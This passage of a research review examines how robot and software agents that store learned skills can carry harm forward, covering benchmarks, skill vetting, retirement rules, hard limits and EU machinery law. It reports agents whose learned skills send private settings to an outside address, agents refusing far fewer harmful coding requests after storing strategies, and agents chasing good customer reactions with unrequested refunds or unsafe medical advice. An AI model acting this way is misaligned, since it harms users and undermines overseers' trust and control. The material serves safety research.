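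Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen tasks, the policies broke a rule in 38% to 56% of their successful runs. Policies that completed more kitchen tasks were not safer. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 81.9% of the tasks and obeyed all the rules in 50.1% of runs, while GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 completed only 43.1% and obeyed all the rules in 52.0%.

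These figures count rule violations, whether or not anything was damaged. Pushing a cup six millimetres along a counter counts as a violation. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, which may mean that the rule or the task is badly designed. Simulated contact forces are also approximate. In a small trial on a real arm, which covered two of the eight kinds of conduct, four of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

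A skill library built only from successful runs starts with safer material than one built from every run, but some of that material could still be unsafe. Across about 18,000 simulated runs, 22% of the successes broke a rule, compared with 58% of the failures. In a second benchmark, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), between 12.5% and 37.5% of successful runs were unsafe, depending on the model.

All of these policies were trained networks. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, tested language models that write programs, on 32 simulated tasks with an obstacle that the robot must not touch. The obstacle stood either beside the target or on the way to the destination, and the instructions told the agent to avoid it. Any movement of the obstacle by more than a millimetre counted as a collision. GPT-6 Astra's results were:

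| Set-up | Task completed | Obstacle untouched | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| With stored skills and a VLA | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With SafeHarness's checks as well | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

With stored skills and a vision-language-action model (VLA), the robot completed half the tasks but hit the obstacle in 62% of those successes. A harness that checked only for task success could have stored all of these successes, including the ones with collisions. The agent had noticed the obstacles. In one run, its written reasoning mentioned a wine bottle, but it then planned a straight path through the bottle.

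### What happens when a robot reuses a skill

Skill libraries exist so that later programs can reuse stored skills, so the third premise is easy to defend. *RoboRSI* (2026) describes a grasping function that an agent revised while working on a single task. The new version checks that it has the right object before each retry and never repeats a grasp point that has failed. Programs then used it in 42 successful runs on other tasks. This revision improved the function, but a harmful one would have reached those programs in the same way.

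Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the kind of skill. If a program calls `place_on_shelf`, the robot makes the same movements every time, and whether they do harm depends on what is in the way. If the skill is written advice, the agent can depart from it but often doesn't. The toast-making agent in the *HexaShell* experiments, for example, followed advice that made it drop slices.

The closest evidence from robots is the drop in Astra's obstacle avoidance from 62.5% to 34.4%. Xu and colleagues report that the stored skills came from scenes without obstacles. The agent replayed a stored skill if one matched the next step. Otherwise, it planned the movement itself and was more likely to take the obstacle into account. The drop was largest when the obstacle was beside the target, with avoidance falling from 50.6% to 19.4%.

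However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the skills, because the agent received the VLA at the same time. Without skills, many runs also failed before the arm got near an obstacle on the way to the destination, so the more capable robot had more chances to hit something. The result also depended on the model. With GPT-5.5, avoidance fell only from 50.0% to 43.8%, and the share of runs that were both successful and safe rose from 22.2% to 31.3%. The skills were harmless where the system learned them, so the experiment shows safe skills causing collisions in new surroundings, rather than the system storing unsafe skills.

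SafeHarness reduces such collisions by checking movements before the arm makes them. The model proposes a route as a series of points, and separate software rejects any route on which the gripper or its load would come within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or pass less than 5 centimetres above it. Near the target, the gripper approaches from the side away from the obstacle. On a real arm, in two tasks with 20 trials each, these checks raised GPT-5.5's success from 27.5% to 65.0% and its obstacle avoidance from 45.0% to 82.5%. Because the software checks the movement, it can catch a bad route from a stored skill as well as one from new code.

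### Following harm through a skill library

Mao and colleagues built an environment to test whether a skill library can carry harm from one task to another. Each task ran in a new software container with a new conversation. After each task, the environment discarded every file, process and message and kept only the skill library, so nothing else could carry harm into the next task.

The agents were software tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run commands. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a script that runs whenever programmers save their work. The script also sends private settings to an outside address, and the user wants it to become the team's standard. The agent turns the job into a skill. Many tasks later, the agent gets a different request, which is only for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project. It follows the skill and sends the private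 settings again, which it would not have done with an empty library.

The benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, three blocks of three harmful tasks alternate with three blocks of three related harmless tasks, and the agent updates its library after each block. Three final harmless tasks then test the finished library. Mao and colleagues had first checked that an agent without skills did no harm on any of the harmless tasks.

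They recorded three stages separately: whether the agent wrote an unsafe skill, whether a final task retrieved it, and whether the agent then did harm. They combined four agents with five methods of learning skills and added one agent's built-in method, for 21 combinations in all:

| Stage | Combinations that reached it |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least one unsafe skill | 21 of 21 |
| Retrieved an unsafe skill in the final tasks | 19 of 21 |
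| Caused harm in the final tasks | 15 of 21 |

The learning method EvoSkill caused harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks with each of the four agents. Another method, SkillOpt, caused no harm in the final tasks with any agent. It did write very general unsafe skills for the agent OpenClaw, but OpenClaw never retrieved them during those tasks. A reviewer would have rated SkillOpt as dangerous after inspecting only the libraries, but would have missed the stored unsafe skills by watching only the final tasks.

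The usefulness of learned skills was a poor guide to their safety. They helped the agents complete more harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but also more harmful tasks in 17.

A control experiment supports the claim that the harmful tasks were the cause. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with matched harmless ones, average harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents completed about as much useful work. In a smaller experiment with two of the combinations, one block of three harmful tasks raised harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and two more blocks raised it only to 41.3%. The 16.0% starting point is much higher than the 1.5% in the control, so it is more certain that harm rose than by how much. Mixing harmless tasks into the same library updates made little difference.

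The count of 15 includes some weak cases. Each combination had 75 final tasks, and OpenClaw with a method called SkillClaw did harm in one of them, no more than OpenClaw without any skill learning. All four agents used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, so a model that is better at checking its own skills might do less harm. Language models judged the results, but a second judge found harm in 14 combinations instead of 15. It also agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 93.6% of a sample, about as often as the reviewers agreed with one another.

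The biggest difference between this experiment and a home robot's use is that half of the tasks before the final test asked for something harmful. Someone could deliberately plant bad experience in a robot's memory, and Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that the effects could outlast the session that introduced it. The problem with the glass on the shelf could arise without anyone doing this.

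### Harm from ordinary experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that gathered experience from ordinary work. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed software bugs for three rounds and stored a summary of the strategies that had worked. Before this work, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the stored strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

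In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents written records of past cases and the customers' reactions to them. The agents tended to copy whatever had earned good reactions. A customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent whose records favoured reassurance told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the records by hand for most of the tests, so the figure measures how agents respond to misleading experience, not how often they would gather it.

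This second result is closer to the broken-glass example, because in both cases the agent learns from an incomplete measure of success. A record of satisfied customers leaves out the cost of the refunds, just as a record of mugs on shelves leaves out the broken glass.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models available up to January 2026 and found agents taking harmful shortcuts from memory and reusing unsafe tools. Safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection, which fits SafeHarness's finding that telling an agent to avoid an obstacle was not enough.

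Both *Practice Makes Unsafe* and *Your Agent May Misevolve* studied software agents, not robots. In the closest experiment to robotics, reported in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents in a simulated household store experience from harmless chores, then gave them hazardous instructions. GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of these instructions without the stored experience and 29.0% with it, and the rate rose for all seven models tested. The longer prompt did not explain the rise. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o carried out 27.9% with stored experience and 23.4% when the same amount of additional instructions replaced it.

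Zhao and colleagues also examined why GPT-4o had become less safe in individual household cases. In about half, the stored experience contained an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting something. In about a quarter, the agent had mainly learned from the experience to format its answers correctly, which made it competent enough to carry out hazardous instructions it had previously failed to complete. Storing examples of refusals limited the loss of safety in related tests, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

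These household agents followed written experience rather than stored robot code. The instructions they received were already hazardous, so the experiment measured how readily an agent refuses, whereas skill misevolution concerns harm on a task that nobody had reason to refuse.

No study appears to have tracked a robot that completed a task unsafely, stored the behaviour as a skill, and later caused harm by reusing it on an otherwise safe task. In their survey of robot programs, Li and colleagues also found no study that measured how many of the changes accepted by a complete learning system later failed an independent check. They cite SEAR, in which a faulty success detector's errors entered the agent's memory as facts. The faulty detector made the robot less successful, but the study did not measure harm.

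The software results could overstate the risk for robots, because a skill that sends private files does harm every time it runs, whereas `place_on_shelf` does harm only when something fragile is in the way. They could also understate it, because an agent that reads a written skill may notice the unsafe step and leave it out, whereas a program that calls a stored function runs that step with the rest.

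Stored experience can also make a robot safer. Huang and colleagues describe a real robot running RAX that turned on the spot and swung the back of its base into a cabinet. From then on, the agent checked every movement of the base against the floor area it would sweep. After another robot hit a camera with its elbow, the agent kept the arm away from the cameras. In a simulated household, *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) pairs rules about hazards with stored procedures for dealing with them, and refines the procedures by checking whether they removed the hazard. In all these cases, the agent could learn to avoid the danger because something detected it. In the glass example, the judge reports a success, so the agent has no failure to learn from.

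### Cleaning the library

Mao and colleagues also propose a remedy, *SafeEvolve*, which checks skills both when an agent writes them and when a later task uses them.

In SafeEvolve, a language model called the critic reads each skill the agent proposes, along with the skill's history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages. A second model may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it may not add anything. SafeEvolve accepts the revised skill only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, the original enters the library with the critic's report attached, so this first check does not keep out every unsafe skill.

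When the library is searched for a later task, SafeEvolve ranks skills by their estimated usefulness minus their risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve marks every skill retrieved for it and retires any skill that collects enough marks. A variant, *SafeEvolve-UP*, protects useful skills by accepting a repair only if the shortened version still works on a few harmless tasks. Otherwise, it quarantines the original, which can later return to the library.

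Mao and colleagues tested both versions on OpenClaw with two of the learning methods and compared them with other protections. The figures are averages over the final harmless tasks:

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, guided by usefulness alone | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a set of security rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
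| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but agents using it had a task completion rate 12.7 percentage points lower than unprotected agents. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss but had a slightly higher rate of harm than SafeEvolve.

The comparison is less favourable to SafeEvolve than the paper's summary suggests. Each row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differ by only one task in how often harm occurred, and agents using SecureClaw completed far more of their work. The version guided only by usefulness removed most of the harm while raising the completion rate, apparently because maintaining a library better also makes it safer. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is in retrieval, since agents using SecureClaw still loaded an unsafe skill in a quarter of the tasks, and those skills could cause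 harm if SecureClaw's rules later failed.

On a robot, SafeEvolve would work only if something detected the harm. A critic reading `place_on_shelf` would find a few coordinates and no obviously dangerous step. The function would be marked down only if the harness detected the broken glass. In simulation, where software can read the position of everything on the shelf, SafeVLA-Bench's check for whether uninvolved objects have moved could provide that signal. A real robot would have to compare images from before and after each movement. ASPIRE's traces already store such images, but its agents use them to find out why a task failed.

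### Does it help that people can read the code?

A common argument for code-as-policy is that people can read the code and correct a single line, which they cannot do with a VLA's weights. Lin and colleagues add that developers can reverse changes to text but cannot precisely undo a change to weights. An engineer can restore an older copy of a network, but she loses everything else it has learned since.

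This argument is strongest for short functions and weaker for code like the 3,056-line perception skill described earlier, where nobody could tell by reading which of the 33 thresholds would fail in a new kitchen. It is also weaker for written guidance, since two models may follow the same advice differently. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either, as the wine bottle example showed.

Even a short unsafe skill may not look unsafe. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, a language model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps in OpenClaw's skills would appear to a reviewer, giving an average of 3.9 out of 5. Agents do not reliably catch such faults either. Shao and colleagues found that agents wrote and reused tools with possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases, even though they could read the code. Some faults are omissions, which a reviewer can only find by noticing that a check is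 missing. The skills that led Astra into obstacles were of this kind, and they had worked properly in empty scenes.

Developers can also reduce a fault in a network without first finding it in the weights. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5, each pair from the same starting position, with one safe run and one unsafe one. They trained the network to prefer the safe runs. Averaged over three rounds of training, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training on task success alone could not have taught the network this preference, because both runs in every pair had succeeded.

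Readable code is therefore more useful for repairing a fault than for finding it. A reviewer could easily miss the problem in `place_on_shelf` among the coordinates, but one simulated run with a glass on the shelf and a check that it stayed upright would reveal it. An engineer could then change the function to look for a clear space before the hand moves in, and every program that calls it would use the safer version.

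## How can skills be updated, withdrawn and contained on a working robot?

Suppose an engineer rewrites `place_on_shelf` so that it checks for a clear gap before the hand moves in. The robot uses the old version every day, and several stored programs call it. Overwriting the old code is quick, but it changes how all those programs behave at once, and any mistake in the new code reaches the arm on the next request.

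In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a slower process, in which a new version first enters a register as a candidate with no control over the robot. It must pass four compatibility checks, a test in simulation and a trial alongside the old version before it takes over. Software then monitors it and can restore the old version.

### From candidate to live skill

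The interface check compares how other software calls the two versions. If the new version adds a second argument, as in `place_on_shelf(item, gap)`, every program that still passes only one will crash unless `gap` has a default value.

The policy check determines whether the robot's existing rules cover everything the new version of a skill can do. If the new version makes room by nudging glasses aside, and no rule limits pushing objects that are not part of the task, someone has to write that rule or forbid the nudging.

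The behaviour check compares records of runs, including success, time, retries, rule violations and anomalies. A version that puts away more mugs can still fail if it also breaks more rules. The recovery check covers what happens when the new version fails halfway. The old function lowered the hand from above, so lifting it straight up was a safe retreat. The new one may reach between two glasses, where lifting the hand straight up could catch one.

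The candidate next runs in a sandbox, an isolated simulation with added noise, delays and missing tools. It then runs in shadow mode, where the old version controls the arm, the new version receives the same inputs, and software compares their outputs. Because two programs cannot move one arm, the new version acts in a parallel simulator. This can show that the new version would have picked a different gap, but not whether its fingers would have touched a real glass.

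How a new version of a skill goes live depends on where the robot works. A version that goes live automatically in simulation may need a person's approval in a kitchen with people in it. If monitoring then finds more failures, rule warnings or anomalies than expected, the software can limit where the new version runs, send it back to the sandbox or restore the previous version.

Qin and colleagues show why skill updates need these controls with the example of a grasping skill whose new version succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips a check of the hand's alignment. Every grasp stays under the robot's force limit, so a rule that inspects one action at a time doesn't detect a problem. Comparing the two versions shows that anomalies rose from 5% to 18% of runs and that the rollback procedure relied on the skipped check.

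### What the staged procedure achieved

Qin and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated arm with skills for grasping, aligning and placing. For each skill they made six harmless upgrades and eight faulty ones. The compatibility checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty versions and none of the harmless ones. Later stages caught the other six faulty versions, which had scored close to the threshold.

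In the main experiment, the robot received upgrades over six rounds, and the researchers repeated this with 15 seeds. Results in the final round were:

| | No upgrades | Every upgrade installed | Staged procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

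The 60% has a standard deviation of 49 points, as nine unsafe results and six safe ones would give. The difference from zero is too large to attribute to chance.

The evidence that the staged procedure preserves the benefits of upgrading is much weaker, although Qin and colleagues conclude that it keeps most of them. Installing every upgrade raised success by 7.4 points over never upgrading, while the staged procedure raised it by 1.9. Both figures are imprecise because the results varied so much. A robot that never upgraded was just as safe as one that used the procedure, so the case for the procedure depends on its gain in success, which the experiment barely shows.

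A second experiment suggests that the gain was small partly because the procedure may have rejected many harmless versions. It caught every faulty version in three settings, but the same table lists a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%, which would normally mean that it accepted faulty ones. The accompanying text instead treats this rate as a sign that harmless versions were refused. If that is what it measures, the procedure rejected more than half of them.

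Shadow running revealed 40% of the problems found before activation, including every case of excessive retries, which the sandbox had missed.

To test rollback, the researchers disturbed newly activated versions with sensor noise, delays and shifted objects. Restoring the old version returned the robot to a safe working state in 79.6% of attempts (the abstract gives 79.8%). About one in five attempts failed even in a simulator, which can reset the scene instantly. A real arm might have to put down a mug or withdraw from between two glasses before switching versions.

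All of these results come from simulation, and the same researchers designed the checks and planted the faults. The upgrades changed parameters, control logic or settings, and the paper does not report that a language model wrote any of them. A language model's mistakes may not fit the four categories as well, so the result of 18 out of 24 is weak evidence of how many the checks would catch.

### Stale skills

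Rollback has another limit in the mug example. Restoring the old `place_on_shelf` would bring back the movement that knocks over glasses. If the new version also proves faulty, the harness has to withdraw both. Deleting the function would make every program that calls it crash, perhaps with a mug in the robot's hand. A safer method is to replace its contents with an explicit refusal:

```
def place_on_shelf(item):
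    raise SkillWithdrawn("may strike glasses on the shelf")
```

Programs that call it can then catch this error and set the mug down on the counter.

A skill can also become *stale*, meaning that it becomes faulty without anyone editing it. This can happen when someone moves a camera, the gripper's pads wear down, or a software update changes the units of `set_gripper`. Li notes that skills in software libraries also go out of date when tasks, tools, underlying models or safety requirements change.

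According to *Skill-V* (2026), existing systems usually add a skill when a task fails and seldom re-examine the ones they have. On a robot, a large part of the reason is that every test takes robot time or a simulated run, as Li and colleagues stress, and there is no obvious reason to spend that time on a skill that worked last month.

Everyday use provides evidence of whether a skill still works without the need for separate tests, but a simple success rate is slow to reflect a change. Suppose a skill worked in 90 of its first 100 uses and fails every time after someone moves the camera. Its overall success rate falls to 50% only after 80 failures in a row, and it takes 350 to reach the 20% at which RATs hides a function. The rate falls much faster if older results get less weight. If each new use reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, the success rate drops below 50% after 12 failures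 and below 20% after 30.

*Skill-V* stores each skill as a contract with a version number and stated limits, and revises the limits when a run's outcome differs from what the contract's criteria imply. If the contract for `place_on_shelf` covers any mug and a tall one hits the shelf, the failure is evidence that the stated limits are too broad.

When skills are stored as code, a harness can run fewer tests by retesting a skill only when something it depends on has changed. An update to `set_gripper` affects only the skills that call it, while moving a camera affects every skill that locates objects.

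### Rules for retiring a skill

The simplest rule is to delete unused skills. The research agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which runs its own experiments, deletes a skill after five rounds without selecting it. On a robot, this rule could delete the procedure for cleaning up broken glass because the robot rarely needs it.

Other rules depend on success rates. *SkillMentor* (2026) removes a skill if an agent succeeds at fewer than 5% of the tasks for which it retrieves that skill, so a skill stays even if 90% of those tasks fail.

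Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, compare successes with failures. Their agent writes text skills for programming problems, and each skill has a score:

```
score = (successes − failures) / trials
```

Ratchet normally retires a skill if its score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. With these settings, the agent's success rate on 40 held-out problems rose by 33 percentage points over 100 rounds. When skills could be retired after only 20 trials with a score of zero or lower, the rate fell by two points. A skill that has had a few unlucky runs needs more trials to show its value, but these are hard to provide on a robot, where each trial may risk breaking something.

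Ratchet keeps retired skills and their records, so it can reinstate them. It can also restore an entire earlier library, but only after five consecutive rounds of poor results. Waiting that long suits programming problems, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences, but a robot should go back to an earlier library after breaking even one glass.

Ratchet's score does not compare the agent's success rate with a skill to its success rate without one, a flaw that matters more on hard tasks. If the agent solves a kind of problem 25% of the time alone and 40% of the time with a skill, the skill helps, but its score is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and Ratchet retires it. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time alone and 60% with the skill, the skill does harm, but its score is +0.20 and Ratchet keeps it. Zhang and colleagues prove that their library cannot fall far below the performance of an agent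 without skills, but the proof assumes that the score measures each skill's contribution, which it does not do in these two cases.

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that directly measures each skill's effect while a language model trains on simulated household and app tasks. The software attempts each task several times and randomly chooses which attempts receive each selected skill. It estimates a skill's effect from the difference in success between attempts with and without it. The random choice prevents a useless skill from being credited for a good one retrieved with it, and prevents easy tasks from inflating the estimate. The software removes a skill as harmful only when even an optimistic estimate of its effect is negative. A robot could run such an experiment in simulation, but in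 someone's kitchen, withholding a useful skill would mean deliberately failing some tasks.

When a skill has an effect near zero, the model may no longer need it or the skill may never have worked, so Zhu and colleagues also check how often the model succeeds without it. *Beyond Gain* (2026) reports an experiment in which a rule that retired skills based only on a small gain removed 57.5% of the skills for tasks the model still could not do, even though those skills needed repair.

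A skill with a good record can still become useless later. In *SkillForge* (2026), where the model and its skill library change together, 57.2% of the retired skills had previously counted as stable.

### A judge that keeps bad skills alive

All the success-based rules depend on a judge. Consider a skill that always fails, and a judge that wrongly passes a share *f* of failed runs. The harness records a success in a share *f* of the trials and a failure in the rest. Under Ratchet's rule:

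```
score  = f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1
retire if 2f − 1 ≤ −τ,  which means  f ≤ (1 − τ) / 2
```

If the judge passes more than a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of failed runs, the useless skill will normally survive. With τ = 0.5, that limit is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. A judge that passes 20 of 100 failed runs gives the skill a score of (20 − 80)/100 = −0.6, and Ratchet retires it. A judge that passes 30 gives it a score of −0.4, and Ratchet keeps it. More trials do not help, because they make the score more precise without correcting the judge's errors.

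With Ratchet's usual margin of 0.10, the limit on the share of failed runs the judge passes is 0.45. A wider margin makes it less likely that a good skill is removed through bad luck, but it requires a more reliable judge. The vision model in RoboTwin 2.0 passed 61 of 101 failed runs. With that model as the judge, a skill that never works would score +0.21, so no margin of zero or more would remove it.

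An evaluator that checks only task completion can justify a dangerous deletion from a skill, even if it makes no mistakes. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) studied what happens when maintainers shorten written skills that a better model no longer seems to need. Across 12 bundles of skills and four model set-ups, tests of permitted tasks justified removing more than 94% of the clauses, and the agents still completed those tasks. But every shortened bundle led to unauthorised physical or privacy-related actions. The deleted clauses included conditions, such as asking for consent, that ordinary tasks had never tested.

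Zhan and colleagues therefore require a shortened skill to pass two tests. It must preserve performance on permitted tasks, and it must cause no unauthorised effects in situations designed to provoke them. For `place_on_shelf`, the second test would include a full shelf, because a model without the line "if there is no gap, ask" might place mugs correctly until the shelf has no space left.

### What a skill's record needs to contain

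Retesting and withdrawal both require a record of where a skill came from and what depends on it. For the new mug function, a useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version and parent | version 2, revised from version 1 | rollback |
| Author and approver | the model or person that wrote it, and who accepted it | finding skills with the same fault |
| Source runs | robot, software versions, tasks, seeds and traces | showing, for instance, that every mug was short |
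| Dependencies | the functions it calls and the programs that call it | choosing what to retest or stop |
| Permissions and scope | may enter the shelf area; objects up to 12 cm tall | checking new uses |
| Tests | starting states, results, and the judge with its version | deciding whether a result still counts |
| History | activations, rollbacks and any harm | retirement |
| Trained models | every network trained on its runs | removing what the skill taught |

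The register that Qin and colleagues describe covers versions, dependencies, permissions, scope, test summaries and history. ASPIRE's entries add the original task and seeds. Neither description includes the judge's version or the networks trained on a skill's runs, and these two details become important when something goes wrong. The law may also require some of these entries, as the next section explains.

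The judge's version matters because changing the judge can change a score even when the answers being evaluated stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) examined this effect across four datasets of judgments by language models in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

Mixing verdicts from two judges can keep a bad skill in the library. Suppose the old judge passed 30% of failed runs and its replacement passes 10%. A skill that always fails has 100 verdicts from the old judge and 20 from the new one, so its record has 30 + 2 = 32 successes and 88 failures. Its score is −0.47, and with τ = 0.5 the skill stays in the library. With only the new judge's verdicts, the score would be −0.8 and the harness would retire the skill.

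A verdict should therefore expire when the harness replaces the judge that gave it. If the traces include the images the old judge relied on, the new judge can assess the same runs again using only model calls. Physical tests need repeating only if the recordings are inadequate or the robot itself has changed. For example, images from just before and after each movement may not be enough to judge contact, so keeping video or force readings may avoid repeat tests.

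### Limits that the program cannot change

Testing will miss some faults, so a robot also needs limits that apply no matter which program is running. Software between the program and the motors enforces these limits. It can cap the arm's speed, keep the hand inside a permitted space, or reject a command. A limit written into a skill offers less protection, because an agent that revises the skill can remove the limit.

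*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes such a system for drones, called DroneServer. A language model sends its commands to a server, which checks them before passing them to the aircraft. One check enforces a *geofence*, a boundary drawn on a map. The researchers flew a real drone inside a cage and commanded it to go to a point 30 metres outside the fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. The check depends only on the destination, so it works the same way whether the command comes from an old skill, a new program or a model that has made a mistake.

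The researchers also stopped two drones by radio, through a link that bypasses both the model and the server. A last-resort stop has to work even if the software that checks commands has crashed. These single demonstrations show that the mechanisms work on real aircraft, but not how often they would fail. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous, because a drone whose motors stop in the air falls, and a robot hand that loses power may drop what it is holding.

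Fixed limits work best for simple boundaries, and the glass on the shelf shows what they miss. The hand has to enter the shelf area to do its job, so a workspace limit cannot exclude the glass. A force limit does not help much either. Suppose the glass weighs 300 grams, its base is six centimetres wide, and the mug pushes it ten centimetres above the board. If the base does not slide, the force needed to tip it is:

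```
weight × half the base width / height of contact
= 2.9 N × 0.03 m / 0.10 m ≈ 0.9 N
```

A 350-gram mug weighs about 3.4 newtons, so a robot that stopped at 0.9 newtons of force could not lift it unless the software distinguished a sideways push from the load in the hand. A speed limit would reduce the damage and give a camera more time to detect contact, but even a slow push can tip a glass. To protect the glass, the robot needs a check based on the current scene, like SafeHarness's minimum distance from an obstacle, which works only if the robot can see the glass.

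Strict limits can also prevent legitimate work. When Zhan and colleagues enforced permissions outside the skills, the unauthorised effects disappeared from their tests, but one of the four model set-ups no longer completed enough of its permitted tasks.

### When the behaviour outlives the skill

Many systems use successful programs to train a neural network. In *HarnessPAI* (2026), programs organise the robot's perception and call a trained network for movements. Once the programs and skills change little, the system trains the network on their successful runs. This is useful for tasks that no person has demonstrated. *TinyAstral* (2026) first improves the harness around a large model, then trains a model with four billion weights to reproduce the large model's reasoning and recovery from errors. The small model performs nearly as well as the large one in about a fifth of the computing time.

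If the training data included a thousand runs in which the old `place_on_shelf` swung the mug low over the board, training would adjust the network's weights to reproduce that movement. Deleting the function afterwards doesn't change the weights, so the network could keep making the movement even though the function is no longer in the library. Neither *HarnessPAI* nor *TinyAstral* tested this with a withdrawn skill, but *TinyAstral* did find that small models trained from four successive versions of the harness each stayed close to their own teacher, so unwanted movements would probably carry over too.

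Zhu and colleagues intend this persistence. Their software retires some skills because the model now succeeds without them, so the behaviour remains after the skill is retired. If a harness used one label for both "no longer needed" and "unsafe", an engineer couldn't tell from the label which skills had been retired for safety reasons.

A faulty skill is easiest to deal with before its runs are used for training. *SkillForge* excludes runs that relied on skills it has since retired. If the fault is found only after training, the engineer can use the skill's record to find the affected networks, go back to a copy from before the training and retrain it without those runs. She could instead train the existing network to prefer safe runs over unsafe ones, as Fan and colleagues did with π0.5, which made unsafe behaviour rarer but did not eliminate it. In either case, she also has to test the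 network on the simulated shelf with a glass on it, because searching the library for `place_on_shelf` will no longer find the problem.

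## What do the law and safety standards require of a robot that keeps learning?

Engineers can choose to log a skill's history, limit the arm's movements and plan for a skill's withdrawal. The law will soon make some of these measures compulsory for robots in European workplaces. The main law is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the EU's AI Act.

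| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery leaves most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
| 9 December 2026 | Products first sold after this date come under the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

The Machinery Regulation does not cover machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, or many household appliances. The robot that puts mugs away in a kitchen may therefore come under other product rules. The regulation more clearly covers a warehouse robot.

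### What the Machinery Regulation requires

A manufacturer has to assess a machine's risks before selling it. If the machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic", the assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. For example, the manufacturer of a robot that will write its own lifting skills must consider dropped loads and new arm paths before the robot has written any of that code.

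The regulation also requires the control system of such a machine to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The system must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of any software that performs a safety function, and the data must remain available for a year. The system must also allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

Other rules apply whether or not the machine learns. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. Logs of uploaded safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its installed software. These records would show when a new skill was added, but the regulation does not explicitly require the manufacturer to keep the runs that produced the skill or the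 version of the judge that approved it.

Software outside the skill library can enforce a movement space, but the limits of the "defined task" are harder to specify. If the manufacturer defines the task as "lift cardboard boxes of up to 15 kilograms", a skill for lifting sacks is outside it. A broader definition, such as "handle goods", would include that skill, but the manufacturer would then have to assess the risks of handling every kind of goods.

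### Does a growing code library count as self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers even a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training, because its behaviour came from learning. That reading would cover almost any robot with a trained vision model. Intertek sells compliance services, and its reading is not binding.

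A narrower reading would cover only machines whose behaviour changes after delivery. It would still cover a robot that writes and stores its own skills, even if its language model never changes, because the stored code changes what the robot does. The wording "behaviour or logic" supports including such a robot, as does an introductory passage of Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 about machinery that "can learn to perform new actions". The case for including it is weaker if the robot only proposes code and an engineer reviews and installs each skill, since that resembles an ordinary software update.

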